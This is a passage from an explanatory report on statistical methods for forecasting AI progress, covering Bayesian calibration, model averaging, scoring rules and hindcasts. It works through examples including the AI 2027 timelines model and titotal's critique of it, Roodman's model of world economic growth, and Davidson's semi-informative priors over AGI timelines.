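The derivative shows how the output changes when the parameter changes. The condition makes the discrepancy orthogonal to it, so δ can't contain anything that a small change in the parameter could imitate. For the machine, the derivative is simply *x*, so the discrepancy can bend the line but not tilt it. To impose the condition, Plumlee subtracts a term from the original covariance *r*:

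*r*_θ(*x*, *x*′) = *r*(*x*, *x*′) − *h*_θ(*x*)ᵀ *H*_θ⁻¹ *h*_θ(*x*′)

*H*_θ is the variance of the part of the discrepancy that adjusting the parameters could reproduce, and *h*_θ(*x*) is that part's covariance with the discrepancy at *x*. The parameters become identifiable, but they may lose their physical meaning. Plumlee accepts this and treats a parameter as determined by reality, the model and the chosen measure of distance.

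His example is a ball thrown downwards at 1 m/s, with a gravitational acceleration of 10 m/s². The model ignores air resistance, so an acceleration of 6 m/s² and a starting speed of 1.5 m/s fit the first second of the fall much better than the true values do. The table extends the fall to two seconds.

| | Fall after 1 second | Fall after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 4.5 m | 11.4 m |
| Model with well-fitting values | 4.5 m | 15 m |
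| Model with true values | 6.0 m | 22 m |

The true values give the worst forecast because the model leaves out air resistance and nothing compensates for it. A prior taken from elsewhere can therefore make the forecast worse, as an accurate measurement of gravity from a pendulum would here. Likewise, an estimate from computer vision of the returns to research helps a model of AI progress only if the parameter means the same thing in both settings, or if the model has a realistic discrepancy term.

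Li and Xiong try to recover the physical value by fixing the average discrepancy over a range of conditions. For the machine, assuming an average of zero over all efforts from 0.2 to 4 gives β = 0.574. Assuming zero only up to an effort of 1, where friction is small, gives 0.629, and entering the correct average gives 0.650. The method's accuracy therefore depends on how well the forecaster knows the average discrepancy. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, extend this approach and use it to predict how chipmaking mirrors behave at temperatures far above those in the calibration data. They report much better predictions than existing methods, but their method still needs an assumption about the average discrepancy.

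*A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* describes Kennedy and O'Hagan's framework as still the gold standard for predictions within the range of the data, but as having serious drawbacks for estimating parameters. The review recommends a tight prior on either the parameters or the discrepancy. Its demonstration calibrates a simulation of tin under extreme pressure and assumes no discrepancy.

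### Several rival forms

A forecaster can use several models with different equations instead of correcting one model with a flexible curve. This suits AI forecasting better because each equation gives its own projection of the future, while the curve's correction fades to zero.

Bayesian model averaging treats the form itself as an unknown. For forms *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on:

p(forecast | *y*) = sum over *k* of p(forecast | *y*, *M*ₖ) × p(*M*ₖ | *y*)

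p(*M*ₖ | *y*) is proportional to p(*y* | *M*ₖ) × p(*M*ₖ)

Here p(*M*ₖ) is the prior weight of form *k*, and p(*y* | *M*ₖ) is its average likelihood over the prior for its parameters. Averaging makes the weights sensitive to those priors. If a forecaster widens a parameter's prior range tenfold and the record rules out all the added values, the form's average likelihood falls to about a tenth, although its best fit and its forecast hardly change.

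Model averaging also assumes that one of the forms is true. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight usually goes to the form that predicts best, even if every form is wrong. Stacking drops this assumption and chooses the weights *w*ₖ for which the combined forecast would have predicted best. With a historical record, it maximises:

sum over *t* of log(sum over *k* of *w*ₖ × p(*y*ₜ | earlier observations, *M*ₖ))

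The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose that form A gave the outcome four times the probability density that form B did for 13 of 24 quarterly observations, and the reverse was true for the other 11. Starting from equal weights, model averaging gives odds of 4¹³/4¹¹, or 16 to 1, so A gets 94 percent of the weight. Stacking gives A 57 percent. If each form captures something that the other misses, the stacked forecast is safer. But this version of stacking chooses weights for accuracy one quarter ahead, which may be only weakly related to accuracy over four years.

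Neither model averaging nor stacking helps when the forms make the same predictions about the past. Suppose the time horizon in the invented record has just reached 48 hours, and the forecaster considers two forms. Under steady growth, the horizon keeps doubling twice a year and gains 8 doublings in four years. Under the slowdown, the growth rate falls linearly from two doublings a year to zero over those four years, and the horizon gains 4 doublings. Each four-year forecast has a standard deviation of one doubling. Both forms fit the record equally well because the slowdown hasn't started, so model averaging returns the prior weights and every set of stacking weights scores the same.

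| Prior weight on steady growth | Chance of a horizon above one working year (2,000 hours) | Median horizon, in working years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 54% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 81% | 5 |

The prior weights directly affect the forecast. With equal weights, the median of the combined forecast is two standard deviations from each form's central forecast and so is unlikely under both. It is therefore better to report the two forecasts separately as well. New data will distinguish the forms only slowly. If observations scatter by 0.5 doublings, one exactly on the steady path favours steady growth by 1.13 to 1 after one year and by 7.4 to 1 after two.

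For now, the weights have to come from judgement, for example about whether investment can keep growing. Equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on how the forecaster counts forms. With three variants of steady growth and one slowdown, equal weights would give steady growth 75 percent. Forecasters face the same problem when they weight the four trajectories that fit the time-horizon record equally well, and when they mix several anchoring methods in a model of research automation.

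### When every form shares an error

Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the forms have in common. Forecasters read the same papers, use the same data and leave out the same causes. Suppose five models each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, plus a shared error of the same size. Their forecasts differ only because of the independent errors, so someone who treats the models as independent would expect their average to be off by about 0.22 doublings, when the typical error is 0.55. Adding more models with the same shared error would never bring the typical error below 0.5.

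One way to allow for structural error is to widen the forecast beyond what the models imply. For the invented record with AR(1) noise, the four-year forecast had a standard deviation of 0.92 doublings and a 90 percent range of 2.2 to 18 working years. If structural error in future growth has a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings a year, it adds a standard deviation of 1.2 doublings over four years. The total becomes √(0.92² + 1.2²), or about 1.5 doublings, and the range widens to about 1.1 to 35 working years. This works better than a discrepancy term that fades, because the added error grows with the length of the forecast. The 0.3 is a judgement, though the errors of past forecasts can inform it.

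Widening a forecast doesn't move its centre. A forecaster who suspects that something very different from what the models predict could happen can reserve some probability for "none of these" and give it a broad distribution. In the example with two equally weighted forms, suppose this option has a probability of 10 percent, with a mean gain over four years of 6 doublings and a standard deviation of 4. The chance of passing one working year hardly changes, but the chance of gaining more than 12 doublings rises from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 150, and the chance of gaining less than one doubling rises from 0.07 to 1.1 percent.

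The probability reserved for "none of these" needs an explicit distribution, because without one it has no likelihood and observations cannot update it. Suppose all the named forms predict the same value with a standard deviation of one doubling, and "none of these" is centred on that value with a standard deviation of four doublings. If the observation misses by three doublings, the probability of "none of these" rises from 10 to 65 percent, and the forecaster should start looking for a new form.

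## Testing a calibrated model

A forecaster can find errors in a model without waiting to see whether its forecasts come true. Tests on simulated records reveal errors in the computation, and tests against the historical record reveal some of the errors in the equations. Checking the computation comes first, because a bug there makes every later result meaningless.

### Recovering known parameters

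Simulation-based calibration tests whether a program returns the correct posterior. The forecaster draws a "true" parameter value from the prior, simulates a noisy record from it, and calibrates on that record as if it were real. The forecaster then counts how many of, say, 99 independent posterior draws lie below the true value. If the program is correct, every count from 0 to 99 should come up about equally often over many repetitions, because for any given record the true value and the draws have the same distribution.

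The posterior is too narrow if the true value too often lies below or above nearly all the draws, and too wide if the counts bunch in the middle. The procedure can also test robustness by simulating noise that the calibration doesn't assume. For example, if the invented record had random-walk noise but the calibration assumed independent noise, about 80 percent of the counts for the growth rate would fall in the lowest or highest tenth, instead of the expected 20 percent.

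A program that ignored the record and returned the prior would pass the test perfectly, so the forecaster should also check how much the record reduces each parameter's variance. In the worked calibration with *a* and *b*, the record reduced the variance of *a* by 57 percent, of *b* by 40 percent and of total growth by 96 percent. Passing also isn't evidence that the model resembles the world, because the model generated the test records.

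### Comparing simulated histories with the real one

In a posterior predictive check, the modeler draws parameters from the posterior, simulates complete histories with noise, and checks whether the real history stands out among them. The check works best on features that the calibration didn't fit directly, such as the largest jump or the longest run of misses in one direction. King and colleagues used this check and found that the Ebola counts in Guinea and Liberia were smoother than nearly all their simulations.

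Suppose we fit a constant-growth model to the invented record, but growth was 0.6 doublings a year faster in the second half than in the first. With independent noise of 0.5 doublings, only about 1 percent of simulated histories show a difference that large in either direction. With random-walk noise of 0.5 doublings per square-root year, about 18 percent do. The difference is therefore strong evidence against constant growth if the noise is independent, but not if it follows a random walk.

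This check is lenient, because the real history has already helped to set the parameters.

### Hindcasts from successive dates

To run a hindcast, the forecaster picks a cut-off date, calibrates the model on the data available by then, forecasts the following period and compares the forecast with what happened. Repeating this with later cut-off dates gives a series of scored forecasts.

A hindcast can use only the priors, inputs, revisions and observations that were available at its start date. METR's later tasks cut the estimate of GPT-4's time horizon by more than half, so a hindcast from mid-2025 has to use the older estimate. The choice of equations is harder to backdate, because someone who knows that growth sped up in 2024 will tend to pick a curve whose growth rate can change.

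Leave-one-out cross-validation provides one test per observation, but it tests interpolation rather than forecasting. The forecaster removes one observation, fits the model to all the others, including later ones, and predicts the missing value. With the random-walk noise above, a missing quarterly value has a standard deviation of only 0.18 doublings given its two neighbours, whereas the four-year forecast had a standard deviation of 1.30. A very flexible curve can interpolate well and still forecast very badly.

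Leave-future-out validation removes everything after the cut-off, as a hindcast does. Epoch AI compared its candidate curves for AI progress by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. Such a comparison supports a forecast only if the unseen data come after the data used for fitting, preferably by as long as the forecast looks ahead. This is difficult with short records: if the forecaster needs eight quarterly observations for calibration, the invented record has room for only one four-year hindcast.

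### Coverage and proper scores

Coverage alone is easy to game, because a forecaster can reach 90 percent by giving ranges that are far too wide nine times out of ten and far too narrow the tenth time.

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to do this, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Three are common:

log score = ln p(outcome)

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

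CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*

The log score uses the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. The Brier score is for yes-or-no events, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event's true probability is *q*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. The CRPS, or continuous ranked probability score, adds up Brier scores over every threshold *x*. *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *x*, *y* is the outcome, and the term in square brackets is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both the Brier score and the CRPS.

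The table compares two forecasts of how many doublings the time horizon will gain in a year. Both are normal distributions centred on 2. The standard deviation is 0.3 for the narrow forecast and 1 for the wide one. The Brier score is for the event that the gain exceeds 2.5.

| Score | Narrow, outcome 2.2 | Wide, outcome 2.2 | Narrow, outcome 3.0 | Wide, outcome 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.06 | −0.94 | −5.27 | −1.42 |
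| Brier score | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| CRPS | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

All three scoring rules favor the narrow forecast when it is nearly right. When it misses by a whole doubling, the miss counts as 47-to-1 evidence for the wide forecast under the log score, while the CRPS differs only moderately between the two forecasts. The log score suits a forecaster who worries about overconfidence, but a single bad miss can dominate the average.

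### What ten overlapping forecasts prove

Suppose a forecaster makes ten two-year hindcasts from ten successive quarters, and every outcome lands inside the 90 percent range. If the ten results were independent, a forecaster whose ranges contain the outcome 90 percent of the time would have a 35 percent chance of this result, and one whose ranges contain it only 75 percent of the time would have a 6 percent chance. The likelihood ratio would be about 6 to 1 in favor of 90 percent coverage over 75 percent.

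But neighbouring forecasts share seven of their eight quarters. If the horizon follows a random walk with a known growth rate, the ten results provide about as much information as three independent ones, and the evidence falls to roughly 2 to 1. Against a forecaster whose ranges contain the truth only half the time, the evidence falls from about 360 to 1 to roughly 15 to 1. In practice the evidence is weaker still, because an error in the estimated growth rate carries over from one cut-off to the next.

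Failures are just as hard to read. One unexpected jump can fall inside eight of the ten windows and produce eight misses.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project published the timelines model behind its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025 without checking what the model implied about the past. The model forecast when a company would develop a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding the company's best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

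The simpler of its two versions extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability. The horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double for the first time in the median case. The model gave about equal weight to a constant doubling time and one that shrank by 10 percent with each doubling, and a little weight to a slowdown. The simulation ran until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland's median estimate of the required horizon was 10 years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic's was six weeks. The model then added time for the system to become cheap and fast, and shortened the whole path on the assumption that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. With Lifland's settings, the median arrival date was August 2027.

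The developers preferred the second version. It first estimated when AI systems would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added estimates for the remaining gaps. Its median forecast was December 2028.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique. One of its tests ran the first version of the model backwards from 2025. This test is easier to pass than a hindcast, because the parameters come from later data, but the model still did badly. With Jurkovic's settings, AI research in 2022 ran at about 0.6 times the speed of research without AI help, which is impossible unless AI help can slow research. Jurkovic guessed that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent since then. Once the model included these speed-ups, the curve with shrinking doubling times also missed the record of past horizons.

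The cause was partly a bug in the code, which interpolated the research speed itself on a logarithmic scale, when Lifland had meant to interpolate the speed minus 1. The table applies both formulas to a starting speed of 1.1 and Lifland's median of 8.5 for a superhuman coder. The simulation reaches a superhuman coder after about 60 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate.

| Months of progress from the start | Speed, published code | Speed, intended formula |
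|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 60 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two formulas agree at both ends, so nobody would have noticed the error from the parameter values. Between the ends, the published code made research far too fast. Correcting it moved the median back by nine months.

The critique's other main objection was to the curve with shrinking doubling times. As in the earlier example of such a curve, all future doublings together take a fixed time (here 4.5/0.1 = 45 months), whatever the starting horizon. An AI system with a one-nanosecond horizon would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one with a 15-minute horizon.

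Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. There are about 20 doublings between one millisecond and 15 minutes, so by the same rule the first should take about 36 months, and the infinite horizon would be 30 years away. The reply is right, but also shows that the starting horizon and the doubling time need a joint prior under this curve. The original model fixed the starting horizon and drew the doubling time separately.

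In the critique, titotal also argued that the historical data couldn't justify the curve. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 observations, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

### What each side conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that many curves fit the record. They defended theirs with conceptual arguments, mainly the argument from infinite horizons mentioned earlier and the idea that planning skills carry over from one long project to another. By late 2025 they thought they should have given accelerating growth more weight than their original 45 percent. Relying on such arguments is a legitimate use of a prior, but the record then contributes little to the choice between curves. They added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

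They also conceded several mistakes. A graph they had publicised as the scenario's trajectory didn't come from the model and contained a separate error. The simulation used their own adjusted estimates instead of the logistic curve they had fitted to RE-Bench scores, and they agreed that the RE-Bench stage had little point. With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve matched past horizons quite well, which they attributed largely to luck.

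titotal withdrew his claim that the write-up had left out one of the parameters, and accepted that a system able to do a thousand-year project would not have to be superintelligent. He welcomed the addition of uncertainty about how fast the doubling times shrink, but still thought the model too complicated for so few observations.

The changes, together with corrections by another critic and the developers themselves, moved the first version's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. The original distribution did not account for this kind of error, but a forecaster could have allowed for it by widening the distribution.

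### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* made enough concrete predictions to compare with events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put quantitative progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, averaged over categories. Averaging instead over the 15 individual predictions, seven of which concern computing power, gives 75 percent.

The accuracy of the predictions varied greatly by category. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the model that matches the scenario, and at 0.66 times the pace in the faulty public graph.

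Forecasters outside the project made similar errors in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey by the AI Digest. According to the AI Futures Project, the respondents overestimated the year-end score on the same benchmark, predicting 88 percent when the actual score was 81 percent, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenues by about a factor of two.

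In August 2026 the project put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent, AI systems would automate coding in mid-2027. The new grading left out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the weak SWE-bench result, so at least part of the rise from 65 percent may come from grading a different set of predictions.

Grading a scenario this way can show that it has gone badly wrong. The predictions for China, for example, had mostly not come true by August. But the grading compares one path with one history, so it can't show whether the probabilities were good. It also can't yet test the disputed curve. Before counting any speed-up from AI research, the constant curve predicts a gain of 3.6 doublings 16 months after publication, and the accelerating curve predicts 4.2. That difference is smaller than the measurement error for a single strong AI system. After 32 months, the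 gains would be 7.1 and 11.8 doublings.

By November the assessment had changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's estimates of the roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. That would put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. In August, even the most aggressive settings of their current model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

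If a rival model had given this result a 30 percent chance, the result alone would favour the rival by more than 7 to 1. However, METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and the model would have given a much higher probability to a true value near the bottom of that range. Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI system that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50 percent and thinks many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier.

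Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on real work. AI systems succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that the original scenario overstates such task lengths more than 100-fold. A hundredfold gap is almost seven doublings. But the scenario's chart referred to METR-style tasks, as Naam acknowledges, so some of the gap comes from the difference in measurement. Forecasters can avoid such disputes by specifying in advance which measurement they will use to judge the forecast.

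### Older forecasts based on computing power

Older forecasts estimated how much effective compute AGI would require and when the world would reach that amount. Such a forecast can be wrong about how fast the inputs grow or about the requirement itself, and the evidence so far mostly concerns the inputs.

Suppose a forecast from 2020 assumed that AGI needed 12 more orders of magnitude of effective compute. If training compute grew 4.1-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency doubled every two years, that would take about 16 years. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold efficiency gains a year, it would take about seven and a half, moving the date from 2036 to 2027 with the same compute requirement. It would take 13 years at the low end of Epoch AI's range for efficiency gains and five at the high end.

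Davidson's Full Takeoff Model seems to have had errors of this size. Kokotajlo says that correcting some badly wrong parameter estimates moves its median from about 2040 to about 2030. Rerunning an old model with the inputs that actually occurred, and changing nothing else, separates the two kinds of error. If its intermediate predictions then match events, the error came from the inputs. The model's estimate of the requirement for AGI can't be tested until AGI arrives or the world passes the estimated amount without it.

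Faster growth in inputs such as compute doesn't guarantee that the consequences arrive early. In his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner projected AGI by 2027 by counting orders of magnitude of effective compute. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* leaves that prediction open, but finds that AI revenue is well below the roughly $100 billion a year he sketched, at about $60 billion by the most generous estimate.

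Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all shifted towards earlier dates over the past five years. In one expert survey, the median date for when machines will outperform humans at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. If forecasters used all the available evidence, their revisions should be about as likely to go later as earlier. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the earlier forecasts shared a mistake. However, the three methods drew on much the same news, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

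## Timelines from economic history and from years without AGI

The record of time horizons covers about seven years, too few to show whether growth tends to speed up over the long run. Two other methods use much longer but much coarser records. David Roodman fitted an equation to twelve thousand years of economic output and calculated when growth would run away. Tom Davidson started from the single fact that researchers had worked on AI since 1956 without achieving AGI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, published both analyses.

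### Growth that rises with size

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year. In 1990 dollars, the series in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when about four million people lived on $400 a year each, and reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019. GWP took millennia to double at first, but its last doubling took 19 years.

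Economists explain this acceleration by the fact that everyone can use the same idea at once. Doubling the number of workers and factories doubles output, and doubling the level of technology as well quadruples it. The larger economy can then invest more in all three. The simplest equation for such an economy is:

growth rate of *Y* = *s* × *Y*^*B*

*Y* is GWP. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, each doubling tends to take less time than the last, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. We can find this date using *X* = *Y*^(−*B*), which shrinks as output grows. *X* falls at a constant rate of *B* × *s* and reaches zero, where output is infinite, after 1/(*B* × *g*) years, where *g* is today's growth rate.

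In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to world population. They projected, apparently in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman added depreciation and randomness. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), gives the full equation:

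d*Y* = (*s* × *Y*^(1+*B*) + δ × *Y*) d*t* + σ × √(*Y* × *Y*^(1+*B*)) d*W*

The first part is the expected change in output over a very short time d*t*. In the second part, d*W* is a random shock. In the estimates below, *Y* is in billions of dollars and time is in years.

| Parameter | Role | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | Strength of reinvestment | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
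| *B* | How much growth speeds up with size | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| δ | Constant loss (negative) or gain | −0.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| σ | Size of the shocks | 4.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.9 × 10⁻³ |

The shocks accumulate, as in a random walk, but they also change later growth. With *B* at 0.55, a lucky invention that raises output by 10 percent multiplies the growth rate by about 1.05, so the economy moves further and further ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Chance can therefore shift the timing of economic takeoff by thousands of years. In one of Roodman's simulated histories, growth explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still has not exploded by 5000 CE.

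### Estimating the parameters

Roodman used maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the record most probable and needs no prior. Rewriting the equation in terms of *X* gives a process whose exact probability distribution after any interval is known, so Roodman could calculate the probability of each observation given the one before it, whether the gap was 5,000 years or nine. The oldest observations get about a third of the weight of modern ones.

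He also checked whether the method recovers known parameters. On simulated histories with a true *B* of 0.55, its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for an older method that adds an independent error to each growth rate.

Roodman fitted four versions of the data. The growth rates in the table come from putting each version's estimates into the equation.

| Data | *B* | *s* | Growth in 1870 | Growth in 2019 | Median date of infinite output |
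|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, every decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.7% | 7.1% | 2047 ± 8 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.7% | 4.4% | 2073 ± 14 |
| From 1 million BCE, every decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6% | 8.5% | 2041 ± 7 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6% | 5.0% | 2060 ± 9 |

The versions give nearly the same results for 1870 but differ for 2019, because a higher *B* can offset a lower *s* in the middle of the record but not at the end, where the forecast begins. Roodman therefore draws all four parameters from their joint distribution when he simulates the future.

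He mildly prefers the first version. Yearly data contain booms and recessions around the trend, which probably bias *B* downwards, and data from before 10,000 BCE include a period before humans had language. The fit to yearly data from 1 million BCE also gives humanity a 98 percent chance of never taking off.

### The industrial revolution and the slowdown

To see whether the industrial revolution broke with the past, Roodman fitted the equation to the data up to 1700 and simulated paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those paths. He repeated this for other dates, each time using only earlier data. Output was also above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, and the four values since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

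If the equation were right, the percentiles would be independent, and the chance of three in a row above the 90th anywhere among his 14 forecasts would be about 1 percent. A formal test on the full fit also rejects independence (p = 0.007). Growth evidently stays above or below the predicted rate for generations, which the noise term doesn't allow for.

The table compares the growth rate that the preferred estimates imply at the start of a period with actual average growth over that period.

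| Period | Implied growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 CE | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Between the 1960s and the 2010s, the growth rate implied by the equation nearly tripled while actual growth slowed. The equation misses the slowdown because it predicts growth only from the size of the economy, not from its recent growth rate.

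The noise term doesn't fit recent decades either. Roodman chose its form to keep the mathematics tractable, and he warns that this may misstate how random history is. His estimates imply a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points for yearly growth in 2019, but growth in his data stayed between 2.9 and 4.3 percent from 2011 to 2019.

### When growth would diverge

The preferred fit puts the median date of infinite output at 2047. If the estimated parameters were exactly right, Roodman's formula for the waiting time would give a 90 percent range of 2039 to 2059. Uncertainty about the parameters widens this range to roughly the early 2030s through the mid-2060s. Assuming the equation is correct, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

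The date depends heavily on the implied growth rate of 7.1 percent. Ignoring randomness and depreciation, we can estimate the time to that date as 1/(0.55 × 0.071), or about 25 years. Replacing 7.1 percent with 3.5 percent, the rate at which output grew in the 2010s, gives 52 years, or 2071. The median was 2031 when Roodman ended the series in 2000, so 19 more years of data moved the median 16 years later.

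The choice of series matters even more. World population gives a median of 2175, and GWP per person gives 2028. The fit for GWP per person is poor, since most histories simulated from its starting point explode before 6800 BCE.

Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite in 2047 or at any other time. He takes the infinity as a sign that the equation is being applied where factors it leaves out become important, such as the time innovations take to spread, changes in people's behaviour, and the economy's dependence on a limited flow of energy. When he extended a related model to include natural resources that economic activity depletes, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that long-run growth is unstable and could surge or crash. If it does surge, he considers AI the most plausible cause.

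### Objections to the long-run fit

**Some of the early income data are assumptions.** For most dates before 1500, Roodman had population estimates but no income estimates, so he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling slightly after the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe. To test the effect of errors, he scaled the oldest values by a factor of 2.7 and modern ones by about 1 percent. The median moved only to 2050 or 2043. But the test shifts all the old values in the same direction, so it doesn't cover errors in the shape of the early record.

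Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* investigates whether growth tended to accelerate between the start of farming and the twentieth century. In the discussion of the essay, he reports that population data up to 1700 give an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range compatible with constant growth. He adds that the data are too unreliable for this result to mean much.

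Another commenter replied with a simpler calculation. Output grew about fivefold from the year 1 to 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the preceding ten thousand years, but Roodman's series shows only 49-fold growth. This is good evidence of acceleration if the estimate for the year 1 is right. If that estimate is too low and output only doubled by 1500, constant growth would imply about a 100-fold increase over the earlier period, which is much harder to rule out. The evidence for acceleration before 1500 therefore depends on a few uncertain numbers.

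**Economic growth may have gone through several regimes instead of following one law.** Foraging, farming and industrial societies grew for different reasons, and Garfinkel doubts that one equation with stable parameters can describe them all. A model with changepoints would give each era its own growth rate, and a single curve fitted across the jumps between eras could look like smooth acceleration.

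Roodman accepts that growth may accelerate in episodes, and that the episodes may all be over. But he points out that Garfinkel mostly tests whether *B* equals 1, when any value above zero is enough for output to become infinite. He also argues that nobody can say which description fits better without specifying how the errors behave. The errors in his own model don't behave as he specified, which supports the episodic view but doesn't show what will happen next.

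Separate regimes wouldn't necessarily mean slower growth in the future. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* discusses a 2000 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who modelled history as a series of exponential growth modes. He extrapolated from past transitions and concluded that the economy could enter a new mode within a century, with output doubling every two weeks or less. According to the note, this is a reasonable best guess, but there is no strong reason why the modes should follow a pattern. With so few past transitions, any estimate of the date and speed of another is close to guesswork.

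Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) uses a change in feedback to explain both the long acceleration in growth and the past 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Labour, capital and technology all increased when output rose. After the demographic transition, when birth rates fell as countries grew richer, extra output no longer produced extra people.

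This is the most serious problem for anyone who wants to date AGI with Roodman's model. Advanced AI could restore the feedback, because a richer economy could build more AI workers. But the equation assumes that the feedback never stopped, so it can't predict when AI will restart the feedback. The post *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* likewise advises against using the model to predict transformative AI (TAI), but considers it useful against the claim that such a change would be unprecedented. Combining the model with a conventional forecast is a better use of it than quoting 2047. Roodman himself wrote in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay that giving the model even a little weight in such a combination makes extreme outcomes noticeably more likely.

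### Sixty-four years without AGI

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) uses even less information. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. It estimates what someone should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive if they had learned only how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956 and that AGI had not arrived.

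Suppose that each year of research has the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. Before research begins, the forecaster gives *p* a prior density proportional to (1 − *p*)^(*N*−2), which has a mean of 1/*N*. This mean is the probability of success in the first year. A year without AGI has a likelihood of 1 − *p*, so *n* such years multiply the prior by (1 − *p*)^*n*. The posterior has the same form as the prior, with *N* + *n* in place of *N*:

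chance of AGI next year = 1 / (*N* + *n*)

The chance of another *m* years without AGI is a product in which neighbouring terms cancel:

(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*) × (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1) × … = (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the forecast:

chance of AGI within *m* years = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

By the end of 2020, there had been 64 years without AGI. With *N* = 300, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2 percent. The table gives the chance for other values of *N*.

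| First-year probability | Chance of AGI in the first 16 years | Chance of 64 years without AGI | Chance of AGI in 2021–2036, given none before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 61% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 82% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 94% | 1.5% |

The first row is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from a flat prior on *p*. Davidson rejects it because it implies that the first year of AI research had an even chance of producing AGI.

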